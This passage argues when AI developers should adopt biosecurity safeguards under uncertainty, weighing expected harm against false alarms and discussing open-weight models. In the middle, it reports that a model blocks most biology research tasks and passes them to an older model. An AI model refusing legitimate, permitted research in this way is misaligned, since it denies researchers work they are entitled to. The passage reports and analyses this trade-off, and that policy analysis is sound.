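Götting and Righetti both think developers should not wait for certainty before acting. Götting argues that wrongly ruling out a danger is far worse than a false alarm. Righetti argues that filters for dangerous requests probably take months to develop, so a company that starts only after a trial has found a problem will be late.

The numbers used earlier show when this argument works. Suppose that safeguards work completely, that their burden is 1 unit, and that a missed danger does *L* units of harm. Safeguards are then the better choice on average when the probability of danger times *L* is more than 1. This requires *L* to be above about 3.5 after a high score (28% probability of danger) and above about 33 after a low score (3%). If *L* is between those values, safeguards are justified after a high score but not after a low one. Someone who thinks *L* is 1,000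 should keep the safeguards whatever the score, so the test can't help them decide whether to have safeguards, though it could still help them decide how strict the safeguards should be.

The argument is therefore only as reliable as its estimates of *L* and of the initial 20% probability, and both come from the theoretical arguments that Götting places at the bottom of his hierarchy. Sceptics who put the initial probability at 1% would need *L* to be at least 64 before they acted even on a high score. They can also point out that safeguards hinder research. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, although it blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser filters, and OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 on similar terms. Such arrangements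 make a false alarm less harmful, so developers need less evidence before acting.

A developer can also correct a mistake more easily if it runs the model itself. Righetti's plan for twice-yearly trials assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards when a trial finds a danger, and he accepts some months of higher risk on that condition. The assumption fails for models that anyone can download, because their developers have to decide once, on the evidence available before release. Some of these models already match recent commercial ones on the VCT.
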